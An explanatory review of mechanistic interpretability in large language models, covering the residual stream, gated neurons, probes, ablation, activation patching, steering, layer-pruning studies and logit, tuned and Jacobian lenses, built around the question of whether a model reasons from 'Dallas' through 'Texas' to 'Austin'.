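# Can the Reasoning of Large Language Models Be Read from Their Layers, Neurons and Circuits?

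## What are layers, neurons and circuits, and what would it mean for them to represent reasoning?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its parts. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training then sets billions of numerical weights. The developers don't specify how the finished model should find, for example, the capital of Texas. Anyone who has the model can inspect its weights, but the weights aren't labeled with what they do.

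A model is a stack of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. A circuit is a few of the model's parts, and the connections among them, that a researcher picks out to study. Whether a person can follow a model's reasoning by studying any of these is an open question. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking, edit the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, predict what a model will do in untested situations, and extract knowledge that a model has and people lack. Watching outputs is a poor substitute for studying a model's parts, because two models can give the same answers by different methods. A model's method may also differ from a human's. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform,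 which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. The model keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer in turn revises these vectors. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

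A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds a vector to the stream. If r(i) stands for the stream after layer i, then

r(i) = r(i−1) + attention(i) + MLP(i)

The attention part computes its contribution from r(i−1). The MLP computes its own from r(i−1) + attention(i), so it works on whatever attention has just brought in. Substituting the formula into itself, layer after layer, gives the state of the stream after the last layer L:

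r(L) = embedding + attention(1) + MLP(1) + … + attention(L) + MLP(L)

The final vector is a plain sum. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the sum has 192 terms plus the embedding. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing, and all layers communicate through it. What layer 3 adds is still present at layer 30 unless some part in between adds the negative. (Each part also rescales the vector it receives, a step called layer normalisation. For a fixed input the rescaling is close to multiplication by a single number, and most published equations leave it out.)

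Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix that determines what to carry, takes the weighted average of the results, and adds it to the stream at the current position. One set of learned matrices controls where a head takes information from, and another controls what it takes. The MLP processes each position separately.

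After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Each total is that token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, that token is e³, or about 20, times as likely.

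Since the final vector is a sum, every logit is a sum too (normalisation aside), and a researcher can work out how much the MLP of layer 14 added to the score of a given word. This measures only direct contributions, and a part may matter mainly through what later parts do with its output. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding passes straight to the logits. Such a model can learn which tokens often follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but very little else. Any behaviour that depends on more than the current token must therefore come from the layers.

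### What a neuron computes

The neurons of a transformer are the hidden units of its MLPs. In the original design a neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a weight vector of its own, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Many newer models use a gated design by the name of SwiGLU; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. A gated neuron has two weight vectors for reading, a gate vector g and an input vector u. With x as the vector that enters the MLP,

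activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where SiLU is a smooth switch, which *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) writes as

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The function returns nearly z when z is large and positive, and nearly zero when z is large and negative. The activation is a single number that scales the neuron's fixed output vector, and the model adds the scaled vector to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors over all its neurons.

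Suppose g·x is 4 and u·x is 2. SiLU(4) is about 3.93, so the activation is about 7.9 and the neuron adds 7.9 times its output vector. If g·x is −4 instead, SiLU returns about −0.07, the activation is about −0.14, and the neuron has almost no effect. If g·x is 4 but u·x is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts the vector it added in the first case. A gated neuron can therefore add or subtract the same vector, which makes it harder to give the neuron one meaning. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons into six classes by the alignment of their gate, input and output vectors. Neurons in one class, called depletion neurons, remove from the stream the direction that their gate detects.

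A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, and only the amount of it that the neuron adds varies from text to text. This makes neurons attractive to anyone hoping to read a model, since each one has a single number to interpret. But models have a great many neurons. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

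### A question with a missing step

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) and has become a standard test case because the answer depends on a fact that isn't in the prompt. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call a question that links facts in this way a multi-hop question.

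A person would probably think of "Texas" before answering "Austin". As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model may instead have seen a similar sentence in training and memorised its ending. We can't tell from the output whether the model used "Texas" or recalled a memorised ending, because the answer would be "Austin" either way.

Given the anatomy above, the two-step route might work as follows. At the position of "Dallas", an early MLP adds a vector that stands for Texas. An attention head carries that vector to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. A later part responds to the combination of Texas and a request for a capital by raising the logit of "Austin". If this hypothesis is right, whatever supplies "Texas" has to come before whatever uses it, which can be tested. A memorised link from Dallas and "capital" straight to "Austin" could also raise the same logit,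 and because the contributions are added together, the model can use both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both.

All of this would happen within one forward pass, a single run from the bottom layer to the top that produces one token. Models can also reason in writing. A model asked to think aloud may write that Dallas is in Texas before it names the capital. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and each of its tokens becomes input to later passes. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another. Writing lifts this limit because a result from the top layer can be written as a word and fed back in at the bottom.

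The two kinds of reasoning call for different kinds of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate the model, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token, from the system around it, which picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Reading a chain of thought explains the system, while mechanistic interpretability, as they define it, explains the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that most methods for finding circuits explain one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to trace. In most of this research, "reasoning" therefore means only that the model computes an intermediate result that the text does not state, and then uses it.

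### Decodable, used, explained

A researcher who says that layer 12 of a model represents Texas might be making any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

It might mean that Texas is *decodable* from layer 12, meaning that someone with access to the activations there (the numbers that the model computes for a given input) can work out that Texas is the state in question. This is a claim about what information is present, and it can easily be true by accident. The activations at the position of "Dallas" surely carry the identity of that word, and anyone who knows which state Dallas is in can work out "Texas" from it, though the model may never do so.

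It might mean that the model *uses* layer 12 for the step. In that case, interfering with the layer should cause the kind of error we would expect if that step failed. If the model still named state capitals but chose the wrong ones, that would be far better evidence than if every answer turned into gibberish, which would show only that the model needs the layer for something.

Or it might mean that the part has been *explained*, in the sense that a short description of what it does predicts its behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a neuron is described as activating on cities in Texas and promoting the names of Texan things. If the description is right, the neuron should activate on "Lubbock" and "El Paso" but not on "Oakland", and switching it on during a question about California should push the model towards "Austin". If the neuron also activates on French verbs, the description is wrong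 or at least incomplete.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three similar conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and misrepresentation must be possible. Under the last condition, copying the Texas pattern into a run about a place outside Texas should be able to make the model treat that place as being in Texas. The first condition matches decodability, and the other two concern use. The third is a demanding test of use because the intervention has to produce one particular mistake, not just any failure.

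The requirement that a person be able to say briefly what a part does comes from accounts of understanding and explanation, not from Harding's conditions. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and allows one to reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but does not explain it.

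The description should have to predict more than the model's answers. "The model names the capital of the state that contains the city" correctly predicts "Austin", but it would do so even if the model had memorised every answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model from one that also matches the model's intermediate steps. Only the second kind bears on whether the model reasons through "Texas".

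### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. To look for the Dallas step, they would collect activations from many prompts about cities, label each with the correct state, train the probe on some of the cities and test it on the rest. Success alone shows only that the state can be decoded from the activations. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may not use this information, and that a powerful enough probe may compute the property on its own. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. The difference between the accuracy on real labels and on random labels is called selectivity. When selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy reveals little about the model.

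Ablation means switching a part off and seeing what changes. The crudest version sets the part's activations to zero. A gentler one sets them to their average over many texts, because zero has no special meaning for most parts. If the answer gets worse, the model was relying on the part in some way, which supports a claim of use, but it is harder to tell how the model was using it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the activations behind a factual answer also carry other information, such as the language of the prompt and the fact that it is a statement about a place. Ablation disturbs all of this information at once.

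Activation patching is more selective. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, called the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt. If the Dallas question is the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt could be "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", for which the right answer is "Sacramento". The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt with the activations of one chosen part replaced by the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves back towards "Austin". Because both prompts are in English and ask for a capital, parts that deal only with the language or the request for a capital behave alike in the two runs, and patching them changes nothing. The experiment therefore singles out the parts that track which city or state the prompt is about.

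The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Suppose, to take invented numbers, that it is 3 on the clean run and −1 on the corrupted run, and that it rises to 2 when the experimenter patches in the output of one MLP. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, gives the standard way to express such a result:

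share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

The patch has restored 75% of the effect, as measured by logit difference. If "Austin" and "Sacramento" were the only possible answers, the three logit differences would correspond to probabilities for "Austin" of about 95%, 27% and 88%, and the same calculation using probabilities would give about 90%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because parts of a transformer work by addition. A part that adds one point to the logit difference does so whatever the other parts have done, while its effect on the probability depends on what the probability was before. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference.

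On the clean run, this MLP received its input from earlier parts that had all processed "Dallas", so its output already includes the results of their processing. The 75% therefore isn't this MLP's share of the work. Patching different parts separately can easily restore shares that add up to more than 100%.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. For example, a neuron might promote "Austin" only when it receives both "Texas" and "capital", and the corrupted prompt might change both by asking for the largest city of the state containing Oakland. Restoring "Texas" alone does not bring back "Austin", so the part that supplies "Texas" looks irrelevant. Corrupting "Texas" alone in the clean run removes "Austin",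 so the same part looks essential. Both results are correct, and Heimersheim and Nanda use cases like this to argue that neither test can replace the other.

Patching supports the claim that the model uses a part, but only for the particular contrast between the two prompts. It comes closer to an explanation when the researcher states what the part does and then correctly predicts the results of patching on prompts that weren't used to find it.

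Steering, the last of the tools, means scaling an activation or adding to it to push the output in a chosen direction. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a property that the model seems to represent, often as a direction in the space of activations. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this as evidence that the feature helps cause the output, rather than merely correlating with talk about the bridge.

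The experiment raised the feature to ten times its maximum, a value that the model does not reach in ordinary operation. It shows that the feature can drive the output, but not how much it does so at normal strength. Ablation, or patching with naturally occurring values, is better evidence for that. Barez and colleagues make the general point that changing a behaviour by intervention achieves much less than identifying the mechanism behind it.

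### Three questions about three kinds of part

Layers, neurons and circuits differ in how their boundaries are defined, not only in scale. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether layers have identifiable roles, whether the activations of single neurons have readable meanings, and whether circuits show how a model reasons.

The architecture defines a model's layers, so researchers don't have to discover where layer 12 begins and ends. But a layer may not have a function of its own. Training rewards the model for predicting text, not for dividing labour between layers. Because each layer only adds to a common sum, several layers can share one task, or one layer can contribute to many. Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components, including layers, attention heads and neurons.

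A neuron is a distinct unit because the nonlinearity, the switch-like function inside the MLP, acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such function tying it to particular axes. One could rotate the whole space of the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically even though the 57th number in the stream would mean something else. Inside an MLP, rotating the values before the nonlinearity and back afterward can change the output. For example, if two neurons of the older kind, which set negative values to zero, have incoming values of 1 and −1, the output is (1, 0). Rotating the incoming pair by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Barez and colleagues call this dependence on the neurons' axes a privileged basis.

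Neurons are therefore real units of computation, but for years most of the field thought they were not also units of meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Whether neurons are units of meaning is now less clear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports small sets of neurons that carry out the step from city to state in questions like the one about Dallas.

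A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, consisting of some of its parts and the connections between them. The researcher chooses which parts to include and claims that together they produce a certain behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Given a passage that begins "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D", the model should continue with "urs", the token that followed the first "D". One head stores, at the position of "urs", the information that the preceding token was "D". A head in a later layer, operating at the second "D", uses this information to attend to "urs" and raises its logit.

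That circuit came from a toy model and is unusually neat. In general, researchers have to decide whether a circuit's parts are whole MLPs, attention heads, neurons or features, whether it should account for a single prompt or a whole class of them, and how much a part must contribute to be included. Rai and colleagues find that published studies make these choices in many different ways. Two careful teams can therefore study the same behaviour in the same model and find different circuits without either making a factual error, such as miscounting the layers. Each team still has to show that its circuit explains something.

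## Do different layers do different jobs?

A model's layers run in a fixed order, so each might be a step in its reasoning. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ask whether layers are the "basic computational units of reasoning" and lean towards yes. In their view, a stack of layers works much like a written chain of thought, with each layer taking one unwritten step.

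Part of their case concerns how many reasoning steps fit into one forward pass. They cite Yu, who found that on a five-step task, intermediate results appeared inside the model but the layers ran out before the final result could appear. They also cite Guo and colleagues, who found that a two-step inference needs at least two or three layers. The rest of their case is that shallow layers process syntax and local context and recall facts, intermediate layers do most of the reasoning, and deep layers turn the result into an answer.

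A stack of layers can take only a limited number of steps, but a model might spread one step over ten layers. The evidence for the division of labour concerns broad regions of the network, and much of it comes from attention heads and neurons that happen to be in the middle layers. It falls far short of showing that a particular layer, such as layer 14, has its own job. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that deep layers often contribute little, which they attribute to a side effect of the usual normalisation scheme that leaves late layers passing on their input almost unchanged.

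### Deleting and swapping layers

The bluntest way to find out what a layer does is to remove it, passing its input straight to the next layer. Write c(j) for what layer j normally adds to the residual stream, and c′(j) for what it adds once layer i is gone. The final stream then changes by

−c(i) + [c′(i+1) − c(i+1)] + … + [c′(L) − c(L)]

The first term is the loss of the layer's own contribution. The others are the resulting changes in the outputs of all the later layers, which are hard to interpret. A later layer's output may change because it depends on a result that is now missing, or merely because the layer's input no longer resembles anything from training. A small total change is also ambiguous. The layer may do very little, another layer may do the same work, or the test may not require what the layer does.

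In an early test on a transformer, reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely affected the model's predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbours, in several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy, except when the changes were at the ends of the network. Without its first layer, a model spread its probability over a great many tokens, and Pythia also broke when its last two layers were swapped. Swapping two neighbours in the middle did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that a middle layer's presence matters more than its exact position.

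From these tests and others, Lad and colleagues proposed that models pass through four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins the pieces of a word or name into one representation | Attention stays close to the current token; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the context | Probes improve quickly, but the model gets little closer to its final prediction |
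| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Clears away features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that averaging over many tokens may hide how particular kinds of token are processed. These are also stages of predicting text, not of reasoning. If a model works out that Dallas is in Texas, that step presumably falls in feature engineering, along with nearly everything else of interest.

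Detokenization now has the best support because researchers have described a mechanism for it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that in twelve models, a few attention heads in layer 1 carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a word, where the layer's MLP combines the signal with that piece. The process is concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers, and its depth depends on how the model encodes token positions, not on the model's size.

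The later stages are less settled. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that has three stages: mixing information across tokens, compressing it, and refining the prediction. The paper found no consistent compression in looped models, which run the same layers several times. It also notes that Meta's open Llama models can do a good deal of mixing in their middle layers, where it would not occur under the scheme.

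### Missing work or unfamiliar input?

Removing many layers at once gives a way to separate the two kinds of damage. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers that changed the stream's direction least. For a vector x entering a block and y leaving it, they measured

distance = (1/π) × arccos(x·y / (|x||y|))

which is 0 if the direction is unchanged and 1/2 if the two vectors are perpendicular. They cut out the block with the smallest distance and then "healed" the model by training it briefly on ordinary web text. Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge in which guessing scores 25%. Scores stayed nearly flat as the cut grew, then dropped suddenly to chance. For the Llama 2 family this happened at about 45–55% of the layers, for Mistral 7B at 35%, for Phi-2 at 25%, and for the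 Qwen models, from Alibaba, at 20%.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, removing the deepest layers except the last one without measuring anything. Even modest cuts of this kind sent Llama-2-70B's scores rapidly towards chance before healing, but after healing the crude method did about as well as the careful one. A few hundred million tokens of web text are unlikely to have retaught the model its general knowledge, so they conclude that healing mainly repaired the mismatch at the cut. Testing only the unhealed model would therefore have wrongly suggested that the removed layers held that knowledge.

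Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found another example of this in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, without retraining it. They skipped a run of middle layers, reversed it, shuffled it, ran its layers in parallel and averaged the results, or replaced every layer in it with a copy of the centre one. The copies did by far the most damage, even more than skipping the layers. Skipping and copying both remove the original layers' work, so the extra damage must come from what the copies add. Consistent with this, measurements showed that repeating one layer pushed the residual stream out of the range of states that the middle layers share.

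Sun and colleagues conclude from the failure of the copied layers that middle layers perform different functions. Their own explanation weakens that inference, because a repeated layer could do harm by overshooting even if its neighbours did similar work. The shuffling experiment is better evidence. Running the layers in random or even reversed order gave better scores than skipping them, so they still contributed something useful on inputs they had not been trained to receive. Repeating layers can also help. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) report in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* that re-applying a chosen block of layers can further refine a trained model's predictions.

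### Arithmetic suffers before recall

Gromov and colleagues also tested the pruned Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Scores fell with any amount of pruning, well before MMLU scores collapsed. The long written answers that GSM8K requires don't seem to explain the difference, because the model's MMLU score still held steady through moderate pruning when it had to write out a chain of thought. However, that score started at about 43% instead of 69%, so it had less room to fall. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

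The distinction is less clear for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday scene. Scores on it fell at once in those tests, but Sun and colleagues classify it as "semantic" and found it less sensitive to layer order than mathematics. Calculation failed most clearly in their experiments. When some of its middle layers ran in parallel, Llama 2 set up a shopping problem correctly but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

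More recent models show the same weakness. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several open models and retrained them on answers the intact models had written. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution. When they retrained every weight on GSM8K problems alone, Llama's score on that benchmark rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning.

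Errors can accumulate in long solutions. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also asked for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% after retraining. The models had no intermediate steps to write out, so pruning must have damaged the calculation itself.

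This still doesn't prove that the deleted layers were where the model did arithmetic. Calculation may be more sensitive to small disturbances, since one that doesn't change which of four options the model picks can still turn a 6 into a 7. The loss also may not be permanent. Shrestha and colleagues found poor arithmetic in a model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens, but they note that the model's developers reported stronger results after further stages of training.

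Multiple-choice scores can hide such losses. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that pruning often damages long chains of reasoning more than MMLU scores suggest, and that pruned models benefit less from extra thinking time.

Arithmetic does not seem to depend on the same layers in every model. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers, arithmetic performance dropped sharply at mid-depth layers in Llama and at deeper ones in Qwen, and the critical layers for writing code differed again. Most deletions barely affected text summarisation. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) places mathematical reasoning in the middle and deep layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, while *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) places most of it in the late layers of a model that also processes images.

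*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) assigns the planning of operations to layers 23 to 36 of a model. On 4,752 problems the model had solved, switching off two selected sets of attention heads in those layers cut accuracy from 100% to 2%. Switching off the same number of random heads outside those layers left accuracy at 98% or more. The selected heads differ from the random ones both in their location and in how the experimenters chose them, so random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison for a claim about layers.

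### Do harder problems use more layers?

If each layer performs one step of reasoning, a problem with more steps should use more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this pattern in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly in Llama 3.1 models. They skipped one layer at every position up to some point in the text and measured how much this changed the model's processing of later positions. In the 70B model, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. The layers in the second half did affect the prediction of the current token. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction and produces little that the model reuses.

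To compare easy problems with hard ones, they computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e(l):

depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by the size of each layer's effect. If layers 20, 40 and 60 have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 33.3. If the effects are 1, 2 and 3, it is 46.7. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of a mathematics benchmark and as the number of hops in multi-hop questions increased, with 20 examples at each level. Another test used trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same work in smaller steps.

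Training for reasoning doesn't seem to change this. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write long chains of thought. They found no significant difference in the share of layers that contributed substantially, and attributed the trained versions' better reasoning to the longer text they write.

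*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly different result from a more controlled task. Models read short family stories and had to name the relation between two people in one word, which required combining a chain of two to ten stated relations. In several of the larger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, plausible answers emerged a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Activation patching on up to 30 stories per setting also showed that models generally started moving information between tokens at earlier layers when the chains were longer.

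That last finding may explain part of the disagreement. A model that starts work earlier on a hard problem uses more layers, but its depth score might stay the same or even fall, because the score rises only when the weight shifts towards later layers. Csordás and colleagues also measured effects on later positions, which leaves out late work that serves only the current token, possibly including a final step from "Texas" to "Austin". But they also examined individual prompts by other methods and still found little sign of late composition, so the score isn't the only evidence against treating layers as steps.

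The design doesn't appear to force models to use a fixed amount of depth. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps of a calculation. Curth and colleagues found the clearest adaptation of depth in models they fine-tuned on the family stories without trying to preserve general language ability.

### When a layer is a collection of experts

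Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, according to *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026). The same layer can therefore process two tokens with entirely different neurons.

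The choice of experts within a layer often matters surprisingly little. *UniPool* (2026) replaced the router of a single layer in the deeper half of Qwen3-30B-A3B with random choice, and average accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 72.1%. The layer's experts can therefore largely replace one another on those tests, but this doesn't show that the model could do without the layer, since randomly chosen experts were still running in it.

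*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed experts from OLMoE, another open model. At the layers tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight active experts lowered the probability of the correct token by less than about 8% on average. At layer 15, the last, it lowered it by about 35%. In a Qwen model from the same study, the effect was not concentrated in the late layers. *Does a Global Perspective Help Prune Sparse MoEs Elegantly?* (2026) measured how similar the experts within each layer were in Mixtral-8x22B and a DeepSeek model, and generally found the least similarity in the early layers. By that measure, early experts should be the hardest to replace, but removing them had the least effect in OLMoE.

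### Why a layer's job is hard to pin down

Because the residual stream keeps earlier results available, a model that finds "Texas" at layer 10 may use it at layer 11 or layer 30. Csordás and colleagues mapped which layers build directly on which others and found that the interacting pairs were not necessarily close together. A layer that joins the pieces of a name at one position may also do something quite different at the next.

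Even the broad boundary between computing an answer and refining it depends on how it is measured. Hu and colleagues located it in three ways: where layers stop erasing what is in the residual stream and start reinforcing it, where the gap between the provisional prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, and where the top five candidate tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final five. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on GSM8K, these measures gave layers 46, 58 and 60. For a small reasoning-trained model on the same problems, they gave layers 16, 1 and 23. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. The boundary at layer 1 seems implausible, because it would mean that the model had finished its main computation by then.

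## Can a step of reasoning be read at a particular layer?

Deleting a layer tests whether a model can do without it, but doesn't reveal what the residual stream held at that point. To find out, researchers use tools called lenses, which turn the activation at one layer and position into a ranked list of words. If a model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas", we might hope to find "Texas" at the top of the list in some middle layer and "Austin" at the top in a later one.

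### Reading a middle layer with the final readout

To make its prediction, a model normalises the final vector, multiplies it by W_U, the matrix of stored token vectors, and applies softmax. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same procedure to the vector h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is what the model would predict if it skipped the layers in between. This is informative only if the middle layer stores a concept along the direction that the last layer uses for the corresponding word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence that it often doesn't. Activation statistics differ more between layers that are further apart, and the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens and unreliable in early layers. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, it fails completely.

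The tuned lens adds a correction, with a matrix A and a vector b of its own for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore good at predicting the answer, which makes it less suitable for finding the steps that lead there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". With layers numbered from 0 at the bottom of the model to 100 at the top, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned only fragments such as "vah". In the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage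 in prediction came from b, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a third lens by measuring how changes to the vector at a middle layer affect the final vector. A slight change to one number in the residual stream at layer 50, for example, passes through the later layers and alters the final vector at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes as the j-th number of the middle vector changes.

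These rates differ from text to text because the later layers aren't linear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. For layer ℓ,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where the average runs over passages, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onward. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix before the usual readout:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

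The single matrix J replaces all the layers between ℓ and the top. If J were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one text. In the Dallas question, a vector for Texas raises the score of "Austin". In a text about oil it might raise "Houston", and in a text about food, "brisket". Over a thousand texts these effects should largely average out, leaving a tendency to say "Texas" itself. The J-lens therefore lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts.

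"Later" may mean quite soon. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the strongest entries in these Jacobians measure the effect of a position on itself and the effects of a few particular positions.

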